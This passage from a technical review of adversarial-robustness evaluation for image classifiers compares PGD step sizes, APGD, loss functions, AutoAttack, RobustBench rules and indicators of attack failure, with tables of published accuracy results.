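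If an evaluator had reused ε/4 on the other 24 models, the excess accuracy would have been zero on 14 of them, at most 0.2 points on three, 1.2 points on one, and between 5.7 and 9.5 points on the remaining six. Two of those six networks are by Wang and Zhang, and the others are by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, Kim and Wang, and Mustafa and colleagues. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, after two ordinary cases. The final column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of attacks built around APGD.

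| Model | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry (tuning model) | 44.8 | 46.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| Carmon | 61.9 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Zhang and Wang | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 36.6 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.4 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 36.5 |
| Kim and Wang | 58.2 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 34.2 |
| Wang and Zhang, first | 60.6 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 69.1 | 61.0 | 67.8 | 26.9 |
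| Mustafa | 13.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The grid has only three step sizes, so the true excess could be larger. The excess must come mostly from training rather than architecture, because four of the six exceptions are WideResNet-28-10 networks, like the model of Carmon and colleagues, and Kim and Wang's model has the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture as the tuning model. The comparison does not separate the effect of the training optimiser from that of the rest of the training method.

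The borrowed step was too short on all six defences, contrary to the earlier conjecture that tuning on an adversarially trained model would favour steps that are too long. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences make the loss unsuitable for gradient attacks, and that PGD with very large steps succeeds because it acts as a partly informed random search.

APGD recovers only some of the attack strength lost on these models. It beats the borrowed step size of ε/4 on all six, but on five of them it does worse than a fixed step size of 2ε, by 2.2 to 6.8 points. A rule that shortens steps when progress stalls will move away from the long steps that work here. Even with the best fixed step size, these five models keep 17 to 34 points more accuracy than under AutoAttack, so most of the overstatement comes from something other than step size.

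One such cause is the loss. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) as a replacement for cross-entropy:

DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( highest logit − third-highest logit )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first label is correct, DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by ten makes it −20/50, which is still −0.4. The same scaling would change the margin loss from −2 to −20 and could make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

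The choice of loss made a large difference on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With cross-entropy, the network's accuracy was 78.94% under PGD at all three step sizes, with or without momentum, and the same under APGD, so its excess accuracy was zero. With the margin loss, PGD with steps of ε/4 reduced accuracy to 40.28%.

Averaging over all 43 models separates the two effects. The fixed-step attack in the table below is PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

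| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

For the same loss, switching from fixed steps to APGD lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by 4.4 points with fixed steps and 5.5 with APGD. On average, then, changing the step rule helps less than changing the loss, though the step rule can be decisive on a single model, as it may be for DINOv2. APGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

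### Random steps

An attack can also avoid repeating the same overshoot by varying its step size at random. *WITCHcraft* does this separately for each pixel value. The evaluator chooses an average step size a, and at every step the attack multiplies each gradient sign by a new random number between 0 and 2a.

On the invented model B, whose errors lie between 4.5 and 5.5, an attack with fixed steps of 4 alternated between 4 and 8 forever. If each step's length is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 8, the average is still 4, but each step has a one-in-eight chance of landing among the errors, wherever it starts. The attack then succeeds within five steps about 49% of the time and within 20 steps about 93% of the time. The chances on a real image would be different.

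The test on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gave these accuracies:

| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.04% | 45.29% |
| *WITCHcraft* | 45.92% | 45.20% |

Random steps gained 1.12 points at 20 steps but 0.09 at 100, or nine images if the test used all 10,000. Twenty-step PGD with ten restarts reached 45.21%, so on this model random steps mainly saved compute. The evidence on longer runs is mixed, however. According to the caption of a separate plot, averaged over eight trials, the advantage on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of steps. On MNIST, the gain was 0.84 points at 100 steps and 0.91 at 500.

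Randomising the step size requires no extra gradient computations, but the evaluator still has to choose a. The paper found that the random version does at least as well as fixed steps except when a is very small, where it behaves much like ordinary PGD. It also found that fixed-step PGD with a tuned step size improved on the settings of Mądry and colleagues, so part of the new attack's advantage in the table comes from comparing it with an untuned one. APGD with cross-entropy later reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.56%, using 100 steps and five restarts.

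### Stopping when PGD goes in circles

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, keep the step size fixed but reduce the computation the attack needs. Without randomness or momentum, each PGD step depends only on the current input, so an attack that returns to an earlier input will repeat the same steps forever. The program can store a short numerical fingerprint of each input it visits and stop as soon as one recurs.

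With up to 1,000 steps per image, this left the measured accuracy unchanged on all 12 robust models tested. It saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models and over 95% on two of the three CIFAR-10 models, but under 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models. It saved 46% on the model of Carmon and colleagues, because loops there often took hundreds of steps to form.

The method does not find a better step size. Doldo and colleagues used ε/4 throughout and acknowledge that it was not optimal for every model. But an evaluator could use the saved steps to try a grid of step sizes. Doldo and colleagues used them for new random starts instead, which lowered accuracy by at most about 0.3 points.

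They also conclude that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than APGD, but one of their results casts doubt on this. In their tests, APGD left the model of Carmon and colleagues with 69.35% accuracy, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with the same loss, budget and number of restarts and a similar amount of compute. The two groups' PGD results for this model agree closely, at 62.02% and 61.86%. APGD also left three other models in the 2025 comparison with about 11 points more accuracy than PGD did, while on the remaining three the two attacks were within about 1.3 points of each other. A problem with how APGD ran on some of the models would explain this pattern, so the comparison is weak evidence against adaptive steps. This does not affect the savings from stopping early.

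### An automatic search on every model

Mura and colleagues use a program to search for the best attack settings separately for each model. They start from the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. FMN alternates gradient steps with small adjustments to a working budget, which it shrinks when the model misclassifies the current input and enlarges when it does not. A single run therefore estimates adversarial accuracy for every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

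Their version, HO-FMN, has 12 configurations, each combining one of three losses (cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR) with one of four ways of taking steps: ordinary gradient steps with either of two rules for shrinking them, Adam, or AdaMax, a variant of Adam. For each one, the program searches for the best initial step size and related values, such as momentum.

The search uses 32 trials per configuration, each an attack of 200 steps on 128 images. The first eight trials spread their settings over the allowed ranges. Bayesian optimisation chooses the settings for the other 24. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how well untried settings would perform and how uncertain each prediction is, and tries the most promising ones. The search picks the setting with the smallest median perturbation, meaning the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. Mura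 and colleagues then tested the best configurations on 1,000 images not used in the search.

A single attack on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, and the search for one configuration took about 263 seconds. At that rate, searching all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes for each model on one graphics processor.

The best configuration differed between models. Ordinary gradient steps with the DLR loss and a cosine schedule that decays to zero performed best on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models. On the other three, this combination came second or third, with a median perturbation less than 1% larger than the best. One configuration was therefore close to the best on all nine, provided its numerical settings were retuned. The choice mattered more on ImageNet. On one of the three ImageNet models, the second- and third-best configurations needed median perturbations 9% and 26% larger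 than the best.

The best initial step sizes varied more than the configurations. Among the six models with the same best configuration, they ranged from 0.053 to 0.299. Three of these six were WideResNet-28-10 networks, with values of 0.081, 0.299 and 0.290, so architecture alone cannot explain the range. This variation does not show that one model's step size would work poorly on another, because the search also changed momentum and other settings, and nobody ran one model's settings on another. On three of the 12 models, the best step size was at the edge of the allowed range, so a wider search might have found a better value.

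Tuning clearly improved on FMN's default settings. For five models, one of the tuned configurations kept the default loss, optimiser and schedule, and it left accuracy 1.9 to 3.1 points lower than the default attack did. Most of this gain probably comes from the tuned values, though the tuned version also replaced the original gradient scaling with sign steps.

HO-FMN's advantage over APGD is much smaller. Mura and colleagues ran APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR, and report that HO-FMN did better on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models. That count uses whichever of HO-FMN's three leading configurations did best on the test images. The configuration the search ranked first beat the better APGD run on four models, tied on one and lost on four. This is partly because the search minimised the median perturbation rather than the accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, the first-ranked configuration won on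 all three models, by 5 to 11 images out of 1,000.

### Sets of different attacks

Changing the step size helps little when the loss or the gradients are at fault. AutoAttack deals with this by running four attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
- Targeted APGD with a version of DLR, run for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
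- A targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another label, also run for 100 steps towards each of nine labels.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

As with several step sizes, a set of attacks can never leave accuracy higher than its strongest member does alone, and usually leaves it only slightly lower. On the model of Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD alone left 59.54% and the full set 59.53%. The main benefit of combining attacks is protection when one of them fails badly. Croce and Hein describe a defence by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. FAB broke no additional images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while targeted APGD left 32.34%, Square Attack 20.44% and the full set 18.50%.

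Even a varied set of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on that defence with twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 were less robust than reported. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points on 13 models and by more than 30 on eight. One of Wang and Zhang's networks fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception was 0.03 points above its published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. In a separate test of randomised defences, all nine results fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

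It would be wrong to blame all these falls on badly chosen step sizes. APGD with cross-entropy, which improves the step rule but keeps the usual loss, went below the published figure on 21 of the 49 models. Targeted APGD with DLR did so on 45. Zhang and Wang's network makes the separate contributions visible:

| Attack | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, steps of ε/4 | 66.79% | |
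| APGD, cross-entropy | 62.03% | −4.76 |
| APGD, DLR | 48.96% | −13.07 |
| APGD, DLR with nine targets | 37.29% | −11.67 |
| All of AutoAttack | 36.64% | −0.65 |

Adaptive steps and momentum account for less than a sixth of the total fall of about 30 points. The new loss and the targets account for most of the rest. Making the changes in a different order would divide the total somewhat differently, but probably wouldn't make the step rule the main cause.

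When its earlier attacks all fail on an image, AutoAttack takes a total of 1,000 APGD steps, 900 FAB steps and 5,000 queries, compared with at most 200 gradients for the final attack of Carmon and colleagues. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers behave well, cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution. AutoAttack also tests models at one budget at a time, so an evaluator who wants a whole curve has to run it again for each budget.

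Targeted APGD takes up much of the cost, and a recent refinement tries to match it with one untargeted run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, leave APGD's step rule unchanged and use two losses in turn. Their Variant A computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy and then uses DLR for the main loop. Variant A+ adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely label, and stops these once that label settles down for most images in a batch. Variant B reverses the order of the two losses. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the following:

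| Attack | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Variant B | 69.55% | 274 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Variant A+ achieves most of targeted APGD's improvement over APGD with DLR, in a seventh of the time. On all 12 models tested, Variant A beat APGD with DLR, and A+ beat A. Variant A+ was within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 models and 0.7 points behind on the other.

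The test models were all adversarially trained WideResNets on which APGD with DLR was already within about 2.2 points of the targeted attack. On the networks of Zhang and Xu and of Kim and Wang, that gap was about 12 points, and nobody has shown that the hybrid closes it there. The tenth label is another fixed constant, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity say this choice needs more analysis. They suggest adding the new variants to AutoAttack, but their results show little benefit from this. When they combined each untargeted attack with targeted APGD, the choice of untargeted attack changed accuracy by at most 0.12 points.

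### Choosing by purpose and compute

The right method depends on how the evaluator will use the robustness measurement. During training, a rough but consistent measurement is often enough. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), which compares ways of making networks robust, ran standard PGD on validation images after each pass through the training data to decide when to stop. For the finished models it switched to APGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack. This makes sense because a slightly weak attack during training may make the model somewhat less robust, but a weak attack in the final evaluation leads to a false claim about its robustness.

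| Purpose | Method | Approximate cost per surviving image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training | PGD with a fixed step size | 10 to 20 gradients | Overstates robustness |
| Comparing versions during development | APGD with DLR, or Variant A+ | 100 gradients | May miss errors that need a target |
| Publishing accuracy at one budget | AutoAttack | 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries | Fixed settings can still fail on unusual defences |
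| Measuring accuracy at many budgets | HO-FMN | 200 steps, after up to an hour of search per model | Search may stop at the edge of its range |
| Testing a new kind of attack | Grid of six step sizes on every model | 600 gradients, at 100 steps each | Cannot repair a bad loss |

It is not yet clear whether attacks that adjust a separate step size for every pixel belong in this list. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets these step sizes from past gradients, much as Tao and colleagues do. Its main evidence, like theirs, is that the altered images fool other networks, which shows little about how closely the attack measures the robustness of the model it runs on.

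Whatever the main method, one more PGD run with steps of 2ε is a useful check that takes little compute. On seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, steps of 2ε lowered accuracy by over a percentage point more than steps of ε/4 did. AutoAttack then lowered the accuracy of all seven by at least another four points. A large gain from 2ε steps is therefore a good reason to suspect the model's gradients. But the lack of a gain doesn't rule out a problem. The network of Atzmon and colleagues stayed at 78.94% accuracy at every step size and fell to 40.22% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who sees no difference between step sizes should change the loss next.

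## Comparing defences without favouring the tuning model

A borrowed step size can change which of two defences looks more robust. Suppose an evaluator attacks two defences, P and Q, with the same step size α₀. Each measured accuracy equals the accuracy under that model's own best step size plus its excess accuracy, E. Subtracting one from the other gives

A(α₀; Q) − A(α₀; P) = [ min over α of A(α; Q) − min over α of A(α; P) ] + [ E(Q) − E(P) ]

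The left-hand side is the measured gap. It equals the gap when each defence is attacked with its own best step size, plus a ranking error of E(Q) − E(P).

In an invented example, an evaluator tunes the attack's step size on defence P and lowers P's accuracy to 50%. The same step size leaves defence Q at 52%, but one tuned on Q would leave it at 47%. Q therefore seems to lead by 2 points, although P leads by 3 when the step size is tuned separately for each defence. The excess accuracy is 0 points on P and 5 on Q, which turns Q's 3-point deficit into a 2-point lead.

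When the step size is tuned on P, any error in the comparison favours Q, because E(P) is zero and E(Q) cannot be negative. A researcher who tunes an attack on a well-known baseline and then uses it to test a new defence will therefore tend to make the new defence look better than it is, without meaning to. If the step size is tuned on a third model, the error can favour either defence, and it cancels out when E(P) and E(Q) are equal.

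In Croce and Hein's results, the choice of step size reverses the ranking of two defences. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, ε/4 was the best of three step sizes. With that step size, the defence by Zhang and Wang keeps 66.8% accuracy and the model of Carmon and colleagues keeps 61.9%. A step size of 2ε lowers Zhang and Wang's figure to 57.3% but gives a weaker attack on Carmon's model. If each model faces the stronger of these two attacks, Carmon's leads by 4.6 points instead of trailing by 4.9.

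Choosing the right step size for each model does not always correct the ranking. Zhang and Xu's defence stays ahead of Carmon's model when attacked with its own best step size, with 62.5% accuracy against 61.9%. AutoAttack reverses the order, reducing Zhang and Xu's defence to 36.5% and Carmon's model to 59.5%.

Borrowing a step size is less likely to change most of the rankings in that data. On 18 of the 24 models that borrowed ε/4, the excess was at most 1.2 points, so it could reorder only models that were already within 1.2 points of each other. Many models are that close, though. In the CIFAR-10 list that Croce and colleagues publish with version 1.1.1 of RobustBench, Carmon's model ranks 35th of 76 with 59.53%, and one extra point would lift it to 30th.

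### Sharing a setting or sharing a procedure

Attacking every defence with one fixed setting makes results from different papers comparable and avoids a new search for each defence. It also removes a conflict of interest, because authors who tune the attack on their own defence lower its reported robustness with every improvement they find. Advice alone has not solved this problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points to 13 defences whose authors overstated their robustness even though detailed evaluation guidelines were already available.

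However, the same α does not make the attack equally strong on every model. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest on all models, because each relies on assumptions that suit some models better than others.

Evaluators can keep most of the benefits of a shared step size by using the same search procedure and compute budget for every defence instead. They test each defence on the same grid of step sizes, with the same losses, numbers of steps, restarts and test images. They fix all of this in advance, along with the rule for choosing the best setting, so authors can't weaken the attack on their own defence by stopping the search early. The search takes more compute than testing a single setting, but the amount is the same for every defence.

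Evaluators should then add attacks designed for each defence, known as adaptive attacks. For example, an adaptive attack on a defence that blurs its input before classifying it has to account for the blurring. Authors may add attacks to the shared set but not remove any, and an image counts as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack. This avoids conclusions such as "P is better against one attack and Q against another", which Carlini and colleagues consider useless, especially when one of the attacks is weak.

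Unequal effort remains a problem, because a defence that ten research groups have attacked will usually show a lower accuracy than one that only its inventors have attacked. It therefore helps to publish both the result of the shared procedure and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. When a new defence is compared with an older one, Carlini and colleagues insist on using the older defence's accuracy under later, stronger attacks. If it claimed 99% and a stronger attack reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

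### What RobustBench requires

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every model submitted to RobustBench's L∞ and L2 rankings, using fixed budgets (4/255 for L∞ attacks on ImageNet). They rerun the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the submitters' figures. If someone else's attack gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that too.

A fixed attack is only fair to models on which it works properly, so RobustBench restricts what researchers can enter. According to the documentation by Croce and colleagues for version 1.1.1, a defence must:

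- have gradients that are generally not zero,
- give the same output every time for the same input, with no randomness,
- classify an input without running an optimisation loop.

The documentation makes an exception for defences with concrete provable guarantees. Croce and colleagues argue that other defences breaking these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences appears.

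Each entry also needs a public paper and the trained model. Authors who want to keep the model private can send it to the organisers, who list the result without distributing the model. The 2021 rules allow temporary entries without a model if the authors run AutoAttack themselves, but the leaderboard marks these as unverified.

The three restrictions don't catch every problem. The defence by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack beat the gradient attacks, satisfies all three. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, but when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

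### Defences fitted to one attack

Defences can overfit to a shared test, which is one reason Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks. Single-step adversarial training provides the clearest example of a defence fitted to one attack.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs about eight gradient computations for each batch of images, including the one that updates the weights, while training with one-step FGSM needs two. But FGSM training can suddenly fail, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

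In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) connect this failure to the step size. They took a network that had overfitted during training with FGSM steps of 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high for 6/255. On a properly robust network, accuracy would fall steadily as the steps grew longer. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has learned to resist only certain step lengths.

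With a fixed step, the network trains only on images one long step from the originals. It can lower its loss on those images and still make errors between them and the originals. The invented model B has the same flaw. Its errors lie between 4.5 and 5.5, and a step across the whole budget of 8 passes over them. An evaluator who reused the training step would miss these errors, while PGD with shorter steps would find them.

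SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient before the step, g′ the gradient after it, and p the signs of g. SORA tracks how much of the original slope remains after a step:

v = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. On a straight slope nothing changes, so v is 1. SORA averages v over recent batches and sets the largest step for the next batch to

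α* = α₀ / (1 − v)

up to a fixed maximum, where α₀ is a constant. If v is 0.9, α* is ten times α₀, and if v falls to 0.5, α* is only twice α₀. This matches the earlier result that the best step on a curved slope is s/b, where s is the slope and b is how fast it falls. A step of length α₀ would leave a slope of s − bα₀, so 1 − v would be bα₀/s and α* would be s/b. The match is only approximate, because SORA draws a separate random step for each pixel value, between 0 and α*. This variation also stops the network from fitting itself to one length.

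Teymourian and colleagues use the same two gradients, g and g′, as an early warning by measuring their cosine similarity, which they call PertAlign. This takes almost no extra computation because training already computes nearly everything it needs. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign, an older measure that takes more computation, began to fall at the same point.

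Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA, using one set of constants, consistently prevented catastrophic overfitting across datasets and architectures. These constants carry over more easily than a fixed α would because they are part of a rule that measures each network's curvature. But the result concerns training and does not show that the same rule would make a strong attack for evaluation.

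### Two models trained against sparse PGD

A defence can also be fitted to an attack with many steps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse PGD, which alters only a limited number of pixels. One, sAT, uses ordinary adversarial training. Training for the other, sTRADES, also penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and altered images. sTRADES is the network on which the lower temperature weakened the study's own attack. The study tested both models against two versions of sparse PGD and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, with a limit of 20 pixels.

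The table gives the accuracy in per cent and includes two models trained for other norms as a comparison. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under both versions of sparse PGD, the random search and the study's own gradient-guided search.

| Model | Sparse PGD, two versions | Random search | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 75.4 and 75.0 | 35.2 | 31.9 |
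| sTRADES | 84.0 and 80.5 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| Gowal, trained for L∞ | 9.4 and 15.7 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Rebuffi, trained for L2 | 15.4 and 19.5 | 18.2 | 11.1 |

Evaluating with only sparse PGD would overstate the accuracy of sAT by at least 43 points and that of sTRADES by at least 24. sTRADES would still rank first, but its lead would shrink from 24.4 points under all attacks to 5.5 points, even using whichever version of sparse PGD is stronger against each model.

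Both models still gained real robustness from their training, since even under all attacks they keep far more accuracy than the two models trained for other norms. The study also ran sparse PGD with the settings from sparse PGD's official scripts, so retuning the attack on these two models might have narrowed its gap to random search.

The gradients of both models mislead an attack about which pixels to restore and which new ones to change. The predicted and true effects of changing a new pixel had a correlation of −0.29 on sAT and −0.13 on sTRADES, so the changes predicted to do the most harm tended to do less than others.

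Sparse PGD is vulnerable to this because it keeps every step, whether or not the step helps, while Sparse-RS checks the true loss and keeps only improvements. In the study's simplified calculation, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to an attack that may change 20, and the attack needs at least ten useful ones to succeed. An attack with no information that keeps every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

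An experiment on sTRADES supports this explanation. When the researchers made the study's own attack keep every change, not just the improvements, accuracy under the attack rose from 58.0% to 87.2%. An attack can therefore succeed with poor gradients as long as it checks whether each step worked.

### Dividing by the accuracy of one architecture

Even if the attacks are sound, the way a benchmark combines their results can favour some models. The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA compares each model's accuracy with the best that adversarial training achieved against the same attack. Kang and colleagues test six distortion sizes for each attack and calculate

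UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of six reference accuracies)

Each reference accuracy is the highest that any of their adversarially trained networks achieved against that attack at that size. They measured these accuracies on one architecture per dataset, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, and recommend using the same values when testing other architectures. This lets someone with a new model calculate its score without training any reference networks.

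For a single attack, every model's total is divided by the same number, so the choice of architecture cannot change the ranking. But the overall score, mUAR, averages the results for six attacks, so the reference accuracies determine how much weight each attack gets. The table adds up the reference accuracies for ImageNet-100 and shows how much ten extra points of accuracy at one distortion size add to the UAR.

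| Attack | Sum of reference accuracies | UAR gain from ten accuracy points |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 356.2 | 2.8 |
| Gabor noise | 369.1 | 2.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 402.3 | 2.5 |
| L1 | 404.8 | 2.5 |
| Snow | 409.1 | 2.4 |
| Fog | 449.6 | 2.2 |

A point of accuracy under the JPEG attack adds 26% more to UAR than a point under the fog attack, because the ResNet-50s were more accurate under fog. Suppose defence P leads by five points at every JPEG size and defence Q leads by six points at every fog size, with no other differences. P then leads by 8.4 UAR points on JPEG and Q by 8.0 on fog, so P has the higher mUAR although Q has the higher total accuracy. Q would have had the higher mUAR if the scores had been based on an architecture that was equally accurate under both attacks.

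The ResNet-50 also influenced which distortion sizes were included in the comparison. Kang and colleagues chose six sizes for each attack so that the reference accuracies fell in roughly the same pattern as under L∞ attacks. The same procedure might have chosen different sizes on another architecture. This could affect how defences compare, because two defences can rank differently under mild and severe distortions.

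A poorly chosen step size also affects the score. If the JPEG attack's step size suits the ResNet-50s but overstates a transformer's accuracy by five points at every distortion size, the transformer gains 8.4 UAR points on that attack and 1.4 points of mUAR. That is enough to change the benchmark's conclusions, since Kang and colleagues' best model trained against L2 attacks scored 50.7 and their best model trained against both L∞ and L2 attacks scored 50.9.

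Retuning the attack only for the transformer would create the opposite problem, because its accuracies would then come from a stronger attack than the reference accuracies. The code published by Kang and colleagues makes a consistent test possible. It stores the step size and number of steps next to each reference accuracy and comes with the trained ResNet-50s, so an evaluator can retune the attack on those too. Publishing the plain accuracies alongside the score would also let readers apply their own weights.

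### Signs that an attack is failing

Evaluators can often tell that an attack is failing on a model without knowing the model's true adversarial accuracy. One warning sign is accuracy that stays flat as the budget ε grows, as it did for DINOv2. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If a ten-class model still shows 30% accuracy at that budget, the attack is failing.

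Another sign is a clear gain from more steps or a different step size. The evaluator can also plot the loss at each step for a few images. The loss should mostly rise during an attack, and if it keeps jumping up and down, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step. As a rough guide, they say that attacks with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million.

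Attacks without gradients have less information, so they should almost never break an image that a gradient attack could not. If they do, as on sAT and sTRADES, the evaluator should examine those images to see what the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a simple random search that tries a few hundred thousand changes to each of about a hundred images. Passing this test is weak evidence of robustness, particularly for randomised defences, because attacks without gradients often fail on them too.

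The evaluator can also switch off the part of the defence that is supposed to provide robustness and attack what remains. If the model still looks robust, something else is probably blocking the attack.

### Six indicators and their fixes

Pintor and colleagues turned checks of this kind into six automatic tests, each linked to a fix:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
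| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Approximate the part of the model that blocks it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average under tiny random changes to the input | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an error but returned a later image that the model classifies correctly | Return the best image found |
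| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving near the end of the run | Increase the step size or the number of steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found a programming mistake called silent success in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. It makes an attack look weaker than it was, whatever its step size.

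The indicator for incomplete optimisation relates most closely to the step size. It divides the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and it triggers if the result is 1% or more. For example, if the best loss improved by 2.0 in total and by 0.05 in the last ten steps, the result is 2.5%, so the attack should run for more steps or take larger ones.

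This indicator can miss steps that are too long. On the invented model B, an attack with steps of 4 stops improving after its first step, so a long run would not trigger the indicator. The test without a budget would reveal the failure, because the attack would keep jumping over the errors. But the fixes linked to these two indicators don't include shortening the step, which is the change needed on model B. Evaluators should therefore also try shorter steps before changing the loss.

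Pintor and colleagues tested their method on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Researchers already knew that most of these defences had flawed evaluations. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, under the original attack, two versions of APGD, and the original attack with the suggested fixes.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
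| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

(For JPEG compression, the first three attacks ran on an undefended copy of the model, and the researchers then tested the altered images on the real defence.)

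Only the ensemble-diversity result comes purely from an attack that stopped too early. The original evaluation used ten PGD steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to zero. APGD did equally well there because it adjusts its own step size. Attacking most of the other defences required changes to the gradients or the loss, and no search over α would have replaced those changes.

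The APGD columns also show why one shared attack can mislead. APGD leaves defensive distillation at 99% with cross-entropy but 0% with DLR, and Yu's detector at 3% with cross-entropy but 68% with DLR. Either version alone would make one of these useless defences look strong. Counting an image as broken if either version succeeds would show that both are useless, but it would still leave JPEG compression at up to 51%.

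As a control, Pintor and colleagues also attacked an ordinary adversarially trained model with 100 PGD steps. Its accuracy under attack was 48%, and none of the indicators of attack failure triggered. The ensemble diversity defence had the same accuracy under the original attack.

The indicators are harder to interpret on stronger models. Pintor and colleagues ran both versions of APGD on six recent defences, five of them from RobustBench, using ten images per model and no limit on the perturbation size. The attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and on three or four for Carmon's. They conclude that the robustness figures for these models are unreliable. The warning is reasonable, but an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255, so these failures don't show that the published accuracies are much too high.

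Pintor and colleagues also note that their indicators detect only known kinds of failure.

### What to report

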